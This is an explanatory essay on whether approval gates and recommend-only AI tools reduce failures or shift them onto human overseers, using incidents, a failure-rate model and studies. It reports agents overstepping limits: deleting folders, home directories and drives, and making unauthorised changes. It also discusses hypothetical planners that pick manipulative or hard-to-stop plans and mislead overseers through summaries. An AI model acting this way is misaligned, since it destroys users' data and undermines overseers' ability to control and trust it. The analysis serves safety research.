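# Does Restricting AI Autonomy Remove Safety Problems or Move Them to Human Overseers?

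## What does restricting an AI system's autonomy mean, and what would it mean for a problem to move?

Restricting an AI system's autonomy means preventing it from taking consequential actions without a person's decision or supervision. Lawmakers have written such restrictions into rules, including the European Union's AI Act, and developers build them into software that writes and runs code. The usual reason is that a person will catch the system's mistakes. Critics reply that mistakes still get through because the person trusts the system too much or approves its actions out of habit. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the phrase "human oversight" for arrangements that differ greatly in how much they allow a person to prevent mistakes.

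### One mistake under four arrangements

Suppose a programmer's disk is nearly full, and she asks an AI agent to free some space. The agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that has learned from text to produce text, including computer commands. The agent can plan several steps and carry them out on her machine. It finds a 40-gigabyte folder whose name suggests leftover files and selects it for deletion, but the folder holds the records of a database she runs every day.

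The mistake is the same under every arrangement. What differs is how much stands between it and the disk.

| Arrangement | What happens | Who can stop the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend-only system (also called tool AI) | The system names the folder in a list and leaves every deletion to the programmer | The programmer, at any time before she deletes the folder herself |
| Approval gate | The system prepares the deletion and halts until she allows or refuses it | The programmer, at that one moment, going by what the request shows her |
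| Supervised operation | The system deletes while she watches and can interrupt | The programmer, if she notices in time; an interruption does not bring back files already gone |
| Autonomous operation | The system deletes while nobody decides on or watches the step | No person; only limits or backups that someone set up beforehand |

Every row except the last counts as restricted autonomy. The programmer in those rows is the overseer, the person who decides on, approves or supervises what the system proposes or does.

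Real incidents resemble the invented one. The evidence for them is largely users' own reports, so they can show how a mistake passes from an agent to its overseer, but not how often this happens. In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported that he had asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent requested permission to delete what it called "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. The deletion included a folder with some 15 years of family photographs, a loss that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists as alleged. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the Trash folder, though he later recovered the pictures through Apple's iCloud. The agent did ask for approval, but Davidov based his decision on its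 description of the files, which was wrong.

When a human supervises an AI agent, the difficulty is having enough time to intervene. TechRadar's *I broke something* recounts how a coding agent, while clearing out a test environment, followed folders that were pointers to a developer's working files. It deleted about 55,550 files in just over 100 seconds, of which 48,218 were live. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case in which another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, asked an agent for a clean-up script. The main difficulty was avoiding the deletion of files in use. The agent tested its safeguard, which correctly flagged his home directory as dangerous to delete, but the clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot stopped the process too late, although he reconstructed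 most of the data from other records.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* is an example of autonomous operation. A user of Google's programming tool Antigravity reported that the agent, while trying to clear a project cache, ran a command that erased his entire D: drive. He had switched on what Slashdot describes as Turbo mode, in which the agent executes commands without user input, so he had no chance to refuse the command.

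Much of the literature uses other terms for these arrangements. A human "in the loop" takes an active part in the system's working cycle, for example at an approval gate. A human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary. A system with the human "out of the loop" runs without direct human input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both approval checkpoints and on-the-loop monitoring in its account of oversight, on the grounds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of actions.

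These labels describe when a person takes part, but not what the person's answer can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes this using the oracle machine from the mathematical theory of computation, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is the human. The paper uses the term trivial monitoring for setups where the human can only halt the program, so any output it does produce is the same whoever the human is. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, independent of the human. In endpoint action, the program asks a single question and the answer becomes its output (a many-one reduction of the problem to the human). In involved interaction, the program can ask any number of questions whose answers affect the result (a Turing reduction).

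Their example is a route planner. It may offer a driver one route, which she can take or ignore, or let her choose between a fast route and a fuel-efficient one. She may also type that she wants to visit her sibling and answer questions until the program suggests the train.

By this standard, an approval gate with two buttons, allow and refuse, is trivial monitoring. "Trivial" describes the computation, not the stakes, since pressing "refuse" would save the database. But with only two buttons, the programmer can't tell the agent what the folder is for or get a better plan out of it. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for a similar reason, since people who take part throughout have more chances to spot a problem before the final output. They also accept that this makes the whole process harder to predict.

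### Objectives, side effects and unfamiliar situations

The reason to expect a restriction to prevent a failure altogether, even when the mistaken judgement stays the same, depends on the idea of a system that pursues an objective. A system pursues an objective when it selects actions for their predicted contribution to some result, and selects again when circumstances change. This definition doesn't require wishes or awareness. In much of machine learning, the result is expressed as an objective function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. Current agents usually receive it as an instruction in ordinary language. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains that such agents can break a goal into subtasks and execute each one without direct human intervention. If the agent on the full disk counts only gigabytes freed, deleting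 the database scores as well as deleting 40 gigabytes of junk.

A side effect is harm that a system causes, while pursuing its objective, to something the objective did not mention. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no designer can list everything in a room that a robot might break. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a system that optimises it may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task.

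Another source of trouble is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that has learned to clean offices and is then put to work on a factory floor, where the same behavior might be dangerous. They worry especially about systems that make bad decisions without giving any sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

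The programmer could lose her folder because the agent's objective leaves out the database, or because the agent, though its objective is fine, learned from machines on which folders with such names were always disposable. Restricting the agent may help more with the first problem than the second. Knocking over a vase seems to require a system that moves things, but a system that only prints a list can still include an unfamiliar folder by mistake.

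### Removal, relocation and partial reduction

Suppose the programmer takes away the agent's power to delete. On the removal hypothesis, the failure needed autonomy and disappears with it. An agent that can only print text cannot erase 48,000 files in two minutes, and a person working from its list is unlikely to do so either, even if she reads it carelessly. On the relocation hypothesis, the list names the folder, and the overseer believes it and deletes the database herself. The restriction has changed who lets the failure through without making it much rarer. Partial reduction lies between the two, with the overseer recognising some of the wrong suggestions and acting on the others.

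These hypotheses are about kinds of failure, so more than one can be true of the same system. A restriction might well remove the two-minute cascade while moving the problem of the single misidentified folder to human overseers.

Amodei and colleagues gave a short early statement of the view that restricting autonomy removes safety problems. They wrote that systems that simply output a recommendation typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas systems with direct control over the world can cause harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. They offered this as an observation about trends in the field and did not test it.

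Mitchell and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the more control a user cedes to an agent, the more risks arise. Their scale of autonomy has five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, whether to go on to another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They oppose building systems at the fifth level, because complete freedom to create and run code could let a system override human control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

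By their own classification, however, restricting autonomy would not remove every risk. Mitchell and colleagues assessed how greater autonomy affects each of fourteen values. They concluded that the risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. They treated inaccuracy as a risk inherent in the underlying model at every level of autonomy, which greater autonomy amplifies. Removing autonomy would therefore remove the amplification but leave the model as inaccurate as before. Their analysis suggests that restricting autonomy would, at best, partly reduce the problem of the wrongly chosen folder. They based it on statements about agents from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles, which they sorted into benefits and harms, and did not count failures on one task under more and less human control.

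They do give a historical case in which a human check worked. In 1980, computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only when they compared different warning systems. This is good evidence that an overseer can stop a catastrophic error. But those overseers had other instruments to consult, while the programmer at her approval gate has only a folder name and two buttons unless she checks what the folder contains.

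Partial reduction is the natural reading of Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, because they describe human involvement as restoring an opportunity to intervene that people will not always use well. They observe that agents' failures could cause harm directly, with no opportunity for a person to intervene. To make such failures less likely, deployers can design systems that work in cooperation with people, which Bengio and colleagues call important wherever incorrect decisions can do significant harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing. They add that a human in the loop is often impractical because some decisions come too fast, and that human bias and error can compound the machine's. People also tend to trust the system more than it warrants, which is known as automation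 bias. The passage is not a recommendation, since the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

Green comes closest to fully stating the view that restricting autonomy moves problems to human overseers. In a 2022 study of government algorithms, summarised by Chiodo and colleagues, he argued that human oversight policies generally fail to address the algorithms' fundamental flaws while lending the algorithms legitimacy. Margaret Mitchell, the lead author of the case against full autonomy, has since moved some way towards this view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which she wrote with Ghosh and Passi, argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The two views are compatible, because autonomy can be dangerous even if the person who replaces it is a weak safeguard.

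### Moving failures and moving blame

Critics of human oversight often complain both that failures continue and that the overseer takes the blame for them. Either complaint can be true without the other. A failure has moved when the same bad outcome still occurs, but now through a person's decision. Blame has moved when people hold someone else responsible, even if what goes wrong hasn't changed.

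For example, the user whose D: drive was erased never saw the command before it ran, so he had no chance to judge it. Commenters still blamed him, partly for switching on Turbo mode. He accepted responsibility but insisted that it was "shared" with a tool capable of issuing such a command. He was not a professional developer, according to an account he gave to The Register that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and Google had advertised the tool to hobbyists as well as professionals. Davidov, by contrast, did make a decision that led to the failure, because he trusted the agent's description. How much blame he deserves for that is a separate question from what happened to the photographs.

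Elish (2019) called the transfer of blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the accountability, and a potentially faulty system stays in place. Chiodo and colleagues warn of the same "scapegoating" and point out that failures in these set-ups are often outside the human's control. This is a serious objection about fairness, and it may also matter for safety in the long run, because a vendor that escapes blame has less reason to repair the product.

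But who gets blamed does not settle whether a restriction works. Suppose an approval gate stopped nine wrong deletions in ten, and everybody blamed the programmer for the tenth. The blame would have moved to her, but her files would still be far safer than before. Whether the restriction works depends on the net failure rate, which is the share of cases that end badly for the person and the system taken together, whoever is blamed.

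## How can one tell whether the total failure rate has fallen?

The overseer at an approval gate stops some of the agent's mistakes, but she also blocks some of its correct actions, for instance by refusing to let it delete a folder that really was junk. Both affect the total failure rate, so counting only the mistakes she stopped is not enough to show that the gate lowered it.

Let e be the system's error rate, the share of its proposals that would end badly if nobody intervened. Let m be the miss rate, the share of those errors that the overseer lets through. Let w be the wrongful override rate, the share of correct proposals that she turns into wrong outcomes. The net failure rate F is then:

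F = e·m + (1 − e)·w

The first term covers cases where the system was wrong and the overseer let the error through. The second covers cases where the system was right but the overseer made the outcome wrong. Every failure falls under one of the two, so their sum is the total.

Without the gate, every error goes through and nobody overrides anything, so the failure rate is simply e. The gate does better only if F is smaller than e, which means:

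e(1 − m) > (1 − e)w

The left side is the errors she catches and the right side is the correct work she spoils, both as shares of all cases.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used this formula to divide up the cancers missed by radiologists who read breast X-rays with a computer aid. They first considered a simpler model, in which the radiologist and the machine search separately and overlook a suspicious feature only if both miss it. They found it unsuitable, partly because radiologists might read an X-ray differently when a machine has marked it.

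Both m and w have to be counted by outcomes. The programmer prevents harm when she refuses a bad deletion, but rejecting a wrong answer does not produce the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants could see an AI model's two leading answers while answering questions on which it had low confidence. Those who rejected an incorrect suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. For such tasks, m has to include errors that a person spots but fails to correct. A refused clean-up belongs in w only if the refusal does some harm, and if the programmer agrees when the agent asks again five minutes later, she has lost only time.

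### The same overseer with a poor system and a good one

Suppose the programmer misses 40% of the agent's errors and wrongly refuses 1% of its correct proposals, so m = 0.4 and w = 0.01. The table shows the outcomes of 10,000 proposals from a poor agent and 10,000 from a better one.

| | Agent wrong 5% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals she lets through | 200 | 40 |
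| Correct proposals she spoils | 95 | 99 |
| Failures with the gate | 295 (2.95%) | 139 (1.39%) |
| Failures without the gate | 500 (5%) | 100 (1%) |

The gate prevents about two in five of the poor agent's failures, but adds 39 failures with the better agent. Although the programmer is equally careful in both columns, the better agent gives her far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct work to spoil. The gate leaves the total number of failures unchanged when e = w/(1 − m + w), which here is about 1.6%.

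This is one reason to expect human approval to lose value as systems improve. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts this and notes that people working with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. But the prediction depends on w, how often the overseer spoils correct work. If w were zero, the overseer could not raise the total failure rate, however good the system became.

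An experiment on approval prompts gives some idea of how large w can be. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed, such as sending a file. Half of the proposals were malicious. Volunteers who saw a conventional short prompt approved 55.0% of the malicious actions and refused 8.3% of the harmless ones. Others saw a fuller prompt, which restated the user's original instructions and explained what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. They approved 24.2% of the malicious actions and refused 14.2% of the harmless ones.

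With so many malicious proposals, the fuller prompt was clearly better, and wrong decisions fell from 31.7% to 19.2%. But with either prompt, the gate produces fewer wrong outcomes than no gate only if more than about 16% of proposals are malicious. If only 5% were malicious and people behaved as they did in the experiment, 10.7% of outcomes would be wrong with the short prompt and 14.7% with the fuller one, compared with 5% with no gate. This calculation treats refusing a harmless action as being as bad as approving a malicious one, which few users would accept. It also assumes that people behave the same way when malicious proposals are rare, which Hossain and colleagues doubt.

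### When the person and the system make the same mistakes

The miss rate in the formula is the overseer's miss rate on the cases the system gets wrong. It can be much higher than her miss rate on cases in general, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for her.

Suppose a laboratory researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI system misses 30%. If their errors are independent, meaning that she is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the system misses it, they jointly miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If she instead misses half of the hazards that the system misses, they jointly miss 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. Her overall miss rate can still be 20% if she does better on the hazards that the system detects. Strigini and colleagues write the joint miss rate as the product of the two separate rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same cases are difficult for both. In this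 example, the covariance adds nine percentage points to the 6%.

Reliability engineers make a similar correction when one human error may affect the next. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park describe a method with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, each with its own equation for the probability of the later error.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses the calculation for independent errors to defend imperfect AI systems. It responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models can recognise laboratory hazards. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that a model working alongside a researcher should not have to meet a standard designed for a model working alone, since a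 hazard goes undetected only when both miss it. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards, adding a model that catches 70% would cut the share missed from 20% to 6%, and even a model that catches 60% would cut it to 8%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who catches only half, the 70% model would cut the share missed from 50% to 15%.

Radpour obtained all these figures by multiplying miss rates and did not measure any researcher and model working together. Radpour says the benefit requires errors to be only weakly correlated, but the multiplication is exact only if they are not correlated at all. The rested researcher who misses half of what the system misses ends up with the same 15% as Radpour's exhausted one. Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case and that they arise when people defer to wrong outputs, but maintains that an AI system's errors stay largely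 uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when the system only advises or audits. This is plausible for fatigue, which does not affect a language model, but less plausible for an obscure hazard that researchers rarely write about, since a model learns from what people write. The calculation also leaves out w, because Radpour treats false warnings as "operational friction" and not as failures. Radpour is right that accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a model is safe to use, but the projected gains are probably too high.

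Data from medicine suggest that the independence assumption can be far off. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, then made a final decision. In one study, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of growths in the bowel. Their first answers were wrong in 23.1% of cases and the system's in 27.1%. If these errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 6.3% of cases, but the published counts show that both were wrong in 13.0%.

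This overlap probably arose because some clips were hard for both the endoscopists and the system. Trust in the system cannot explain it, because the endoscopists had not yet seen the system's answers. On the clips that the system got wrong, their error rate rose from 48% before they saw its answer to 58% after, and trust may have contributed to that rise. Estimating m from their unaided accuracy on all the clips would have given 23%, less than half the true figure.

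Even when two good judges are combined under a general rule, their joint performance still has to be measured. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn two calibrated probability estimates into a yes-or-no decision. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The paper proves that any such rule, unless it essentially always follows the same judge, will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. The result leaves room for one judge to correct only the other's "obvious" errors. An approval gate might work this way if the overseer refused only plainly wrong proposals, but she would then miss the subtle errors.

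### What is the alternative to the gate?

Whether a gate has reduced failures also depends on what would happen without it. The system might act alone, a person might do the work without the system, or nobody might do it. Two studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show how much this matters. One is the endoscopy study, and in the other, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee scans with help from a simulated AI system. The rates below come from the published counts.

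| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone: wrong | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| System alone: wrong (e) | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Doctors using the system: wrong (F) | 22.7% | 19.8% |
| System's errors that survived (m) | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| System's correct answers overridden (w) | 20.0% | 5.5% |

The endoscopists and the system together did better than either alone. The radiologists did slightly better with the system than without it, but worse than the system would have done by itself. They corrected more of the system's errors than the endoscopists did, about two thirds compared with about two fifths, but they also overrode a fifth of its correct answers.

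Doctors made fewer errors with the system than without it in all seven studies, but doctors using the system made fewer errors than the system alone in only three. In the other four, whether the combination reduced errors depends on whether the baseline is the doctors alone or the system alone.

Campagner and colleagues call the four disappointing cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. The knee study does not fit that explanation well, because the radiologists' main problem was too little trust in the system. They failed to correct 103 of the system's errors, but made wrong decisions in 249 cases where the system was right. In 238 of those 249 cases, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it.

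The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital considering an AI aid should compare its doctors with and without it. Radpour cites one such comparison, in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians used AI support. This is good evidence for giving clinicians the aid, but it doesn't show whether their approval makes the AI safer. A company deciding whether to let an agent act without approval needs to know how the agent performs alone.

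A strict approval requirement sometimes leads people to stop using the system. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had supervised AI agents on tasks such as booking travel. One said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself". In that case, the relevant failure rate is that of a person working alone.

The same thing can happen in formal safety tests. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for deciding which cases an office agent may handle and which must go to a human reviewer. When the calculation assumed that reviewers succeed 80% of the time, 311 of 496 policies met the standard only by sending every case to a reviewer and leaving none to the agent.

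If nobody does the task, the agent deletes nothing by mistake, but the programmer's disk fills up and her database may stop working. A failure count that ignores undone work would miss these problems and make every ban look like a complete success.

### Severity and volume

The net failure rate counts every bad outcome equally, which is misleading for many decisions because accepting an error does more harm than rejecting something useful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers. A worker who rejects correct advice can still rely on her training and supervisors, while one who follows incorrect advice may give a patient the wrong dose.

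Suppose that losing the database is ten times as bad as a wrongly refused clean-up. With the better agent, which is wrong 1% of the time, the gate still raises the number of failures from 100 to 139 in 10,000, but it cuts the number of serious ones from 100 to 40. If a wrongful refusal counts as one unit of harm, total harm falls from 1,000 units to 499. The break-even error rate drops from 1.6% to about 0.17%. For both prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, the same weighting would lower it from about 16% to 1.8%. This difference in severity is the best argument for keeping an approval gate on a system that is usually right, and it applies mainly to actions that are hard to undo.

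Weighting errors by the harm they do can also weaken the case for human involvement. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how a computer aid could reduce a person's errors on common, easy cases while increasing them on rare, difficult ones. If errors on difficult cases do more harm, total harm may rise while the error rate falls. They add that an aid may lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group, which an overall rate would not show.

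Restrictions also change how much work gets done, so a fair comparison includes all the jobs that need doing, whoever does them. Suppose the programmer's company has 1,000 clean-up jobs a month, and the better agent, acting alone, would do them all with ten failures. With the gate, the staff have time to approve only 300, of which about four fail. The company sees fewer accidents, although each approved job is more likely to go wrong. If the staff do the other 700 by hand and get 2% of them wrong, that adds 14 failures, for a total of about 18.

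A restriction can speed up the work. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents, and found that checks at selected points cut the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. The earlier checks saved time because people caught errors before the agents built on them.

The amount of review needed also depends on more than the system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

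### Why the terms cannot be changed one at a time

The worked example kept m and w fixed while e fell from 5% to 1%, but real overseers are unlikely to be so consistent. People who seldom see an error tend to check less carefully, so m may rise as e falls. They may also refuse less often, which would lower w. If m rose from 0.4 to 0.7 with the better agent and w stayed at 1%, the failure rate with the gate would be 1.69% instead of 1.39%. If w also fell to 0.2%, the rate would be 0.90%, slightly below the 1% for the agent alone. Whether the gate raises or lowers the failure rate can therefore depend on how people adapt to a more reliable system.

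The overseer's behaviour can change even when the system does not. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rate for code written by AI agents rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience. By itself, this could mean a higher m, a lower w or both. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers' capacity does not grow when agents produce more code, so m may rise with the number of proposals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly objects to treating AI systems like human employees, because the systems may produce more than people can realistically review and their errors are more likely to share a common cause.

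Changing how the system presents its answers can also move m and w in opposite directions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI assistance for people judging whether statements were true. Some forms helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and did not improve accuracy overall. A more persuasive explanation may therefore reduce wrongful overrides but also let more errors through.

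This makes it difficult to predict a gate's effect from an experiment. Strigini and colleagues noted that fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, while trials include a much higher proportion of women with cancer so that they can finish in a reasonable time. People reading the scans may behave differently when they expect to find cancer than when they almost never find it. A trial that measures the net failure rate directly gives the correct rate for the mix of cases it used. The formula can adjust that rate to the mix found in ordinary practice, but only if m and w stay the same there.

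## Do side effects disappear when the system only recommends?

Side effects start with the choice of a plan, so a system that only recommends plans can still choose a harmful one. How much harm the restriction prevents depends on whether the harm comes from the system's own actions, the plan it recommends, or many people following similar advice.

### How an omission turns into damage

Suppose the agent on the programmer's full disk scores plans only by the space they free. It considers three plans and predicts the results.

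| Plan | Space freed | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Empty the cache | 25 GB | None |
| Delete the large folder | 40 GB | The database is gone |
| Do both | 65 GB | The database is gone |

The agent chooses to do both. It may have correctly predicted that the database would disappear, but its score doesn't count that loss. Let T be a plan's benefit to the task and R its effect on everything else the programmer values. She wants the plan with the highest T + R, while the agent picks the one with the highest T. If losing the database is as bad for her as losing 1,000 gigabytes of space, the cache plan is worth 25 to her and the agent's choice is worth −935.

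Leaving something out of the objective causes damage only if that thing gets in the way of achieving it. The objective also leaves out the photographs on her other drive, but they are safe because deleting them would not free any space on this one. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disturbance is more likely to do harm than good.

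Instructions in ordinary language leave things out too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 76 pairs of harmless tasks that were identical except that one version stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Depending on the underlying model, the agent went beyond its task in 0% to 3.9% of runs with that statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The effect was much smaller, 2.6 percentage points for one model, in a larger set of tasks that also varied in other ways. Stating limits can therefore help, but only with the limits that the user thinks of.

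A more general remedy would be to penalise the agent for making unnecessary changes. Amodei and colleagues explain why this is difficult. An agent penalised for every difference from the starting state would also resist changes other people make, so ours might try to stop the database from saving new records. The designer could instead penalise differences from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But doing nothing can be harmful, for example when a robot is already carrying a heavy box.

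"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising an agent for having influence, measured by how precisely it can control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives an agent very little influence, because the agent can only press it or not. The measure would also underrate the influence of a system that can only recommend "delete" or "keep", even though its answer could lead someone to delete a database they need.

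### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

The best-known proposal for an AI that plans but does not act came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute was a research group that expected AI systems to become far more intelligent than people and wanted to give them goals compatible with human values. Karnofsky thought that even a carefully designed goal would probably lead to disaster, and that the institute had overlooked this safer kind of system.

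He compared two programs that both use the available data to work out which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other high-scoring options, and a person decides what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

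Karnofsky argued that, besides giving humans a veto, a tool has no overall goal that what it displays could serve, so there is no reason to expect the display to be misleading by design. He also believed that programmers could nearly always leave out the step that carries out an action, because most software keeps it separate from the step that chooses the action. But he accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. So even on his account, a tool could recommend deleting the programmer's database.

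Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. A sizable plan has more consequences than a person can read, so the program needs a rule for choosing what to show. If the rule is to make the user's beliefs as accurate as possible, the program has to choose between explanations by predicting how she will react to each. The display then has its own objective, which can leave things out just as the original objective did.

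Yudkowsky also doubted that people could recognise a bad plan. A chess computer can recommend moving a pawn, but the full justification for the move is a search through billions of positions. A system might propose a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would work. He did not conclude that human approval was worthless, but he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely how much it adds.

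Stuart Armstrong extended this argument in *Tools versus agents*, suggesting that a dangerous plan would probably not look dangerous. It would consist of steps such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, and people would depend on the system's summary to learn what those steps would lead to. Armstrong therefore called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". Developers could not simply train the system by picking the best summaries, because they would first have to know what each plan would do.

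Armstrong did find one advantage in having people carry out the plan. They would become suspicious and stop if the early steps did obvious harm. But he feared that a highly intelligent planner would anticipate this and favour plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late.

Whether that fear is justified depends on how the system scores plans. A more persuasive plan can score higher if the system scores each plan by what would happen after a person reads it, but not if the system scores each plan as though someone will carry it out and then reports the results. A commenter on Armstrong's post drew this distinction, and Karnofsky seems to have had the second kind of program in mind. His defence against deliberate manipulation is reasonable for such a program, but it does not address Yudkowsky's point about plans that people cannot judge.

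Ordinary software can fail this way without any manipulation. A clean-up tool might list each folder's name and size because its designer was thinking about disk space. A designer who forgot about databases when writing the score may well forget them when designing the display. If the tool also showed when each folder was last changed, the programmer would see that the large one had changed that morning.

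### Steps that nobody requested

The case that restricting autonomy removes safety problems is strongest for side effects caused by an agent's own extra steps. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, describes a model that created more than 23 permanent filters when asked for a one-time email clean-up. If the model had only been able to write advice, the mailbox would have stayed as it was.

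*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models on 201 tasks each, involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised. About half of these runs had effects outside the workspace, such as a message to the wrong person. Unauthorised changes also occurred in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and a test that checked only whether the agent finished the job would have counted these runs as successes. The study used a strict definition of authorisation and did not measure how much harm each change did.

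Asking before acting seems to prevent many of these steps. Qu and colleagues compared four agent products in about 7,500 runs on ordinary programming tasks. In the three products that let the agent continue with little interruption, it went beyond the task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The products differ in other ways, so the requests for permission may not explain the whole gap. But OpenHands completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, which suggests that its lower rate did not come from doing less work.

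A recommend-only system would bring the rate to zero if it could not act at all. But it may need to take actions such as opening files or searching the web before it can recommend anything, and a search query could reveal a password. Karnofsky anticipated this problem and suggested that a tool should work with the data it already has, perhaps with a fixed set of safe ways to collect more, and recommend any further data collection to a person.

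The best argument for recommend-only systems is that people can correct a mistake in text before it changes anything in the world. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes the contrast with systems that act: "Tool use turns model mistakes into state changes." If a list names the wrong folder, the programmer can open the folder, ask a colleague or return to the list tomorrow. Armstrong pointed out that even a list of bad plans can be useful, because it shows the developers what the system has misunderstood.

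Undoing damage afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared two safeguards for programming agents. One checked the effects of each command before they became permanent. The other let the command run, then showed the agent what had changed so that it could reverse the damage. Among 102 runs with a dangerous command, 35.3% ended in harm under the second safeguard, about four times as many as under the first. Part of the reason is that some actions can't be reversed. An agent can restore a deleted file if it has a copy, but it can't take back a password it has already sent.

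An approval gate gives the programmer less time to notice a mistake. If she deleted the folders herself, she might notice something partway through, but once she approves the deletion, the agent can finish before she has second thoughts.

### Harm contained in the plan

If the harm is part of the plan, restricting the system to recommendations passes the problem to whoever reads the plan. This would happen with many of the failures in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Its published rates imply that about 236 of the 337 runs with unauthorised changes came from tasks that made it easy to choose the wrong item, or to guess when the request was unclear. Only about 100 came from tasks that made it easy to add a step, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. A recommend-only assistant could not post the comment, but its draft could still contain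 the wrong item.

One of the unclear requests was to forward an email from Alice called "Q3 Plan", when Alice had sent two emails with that subject. An agent that guesses may send the wrong one. A recommend-only assistant that guesses will draft the same message for the user to send. The user knows which email she meant, so she is in a good position to catch the mistake. But if the draft shows only the subject line, it will look right to her either way, because both emails have the same subject.

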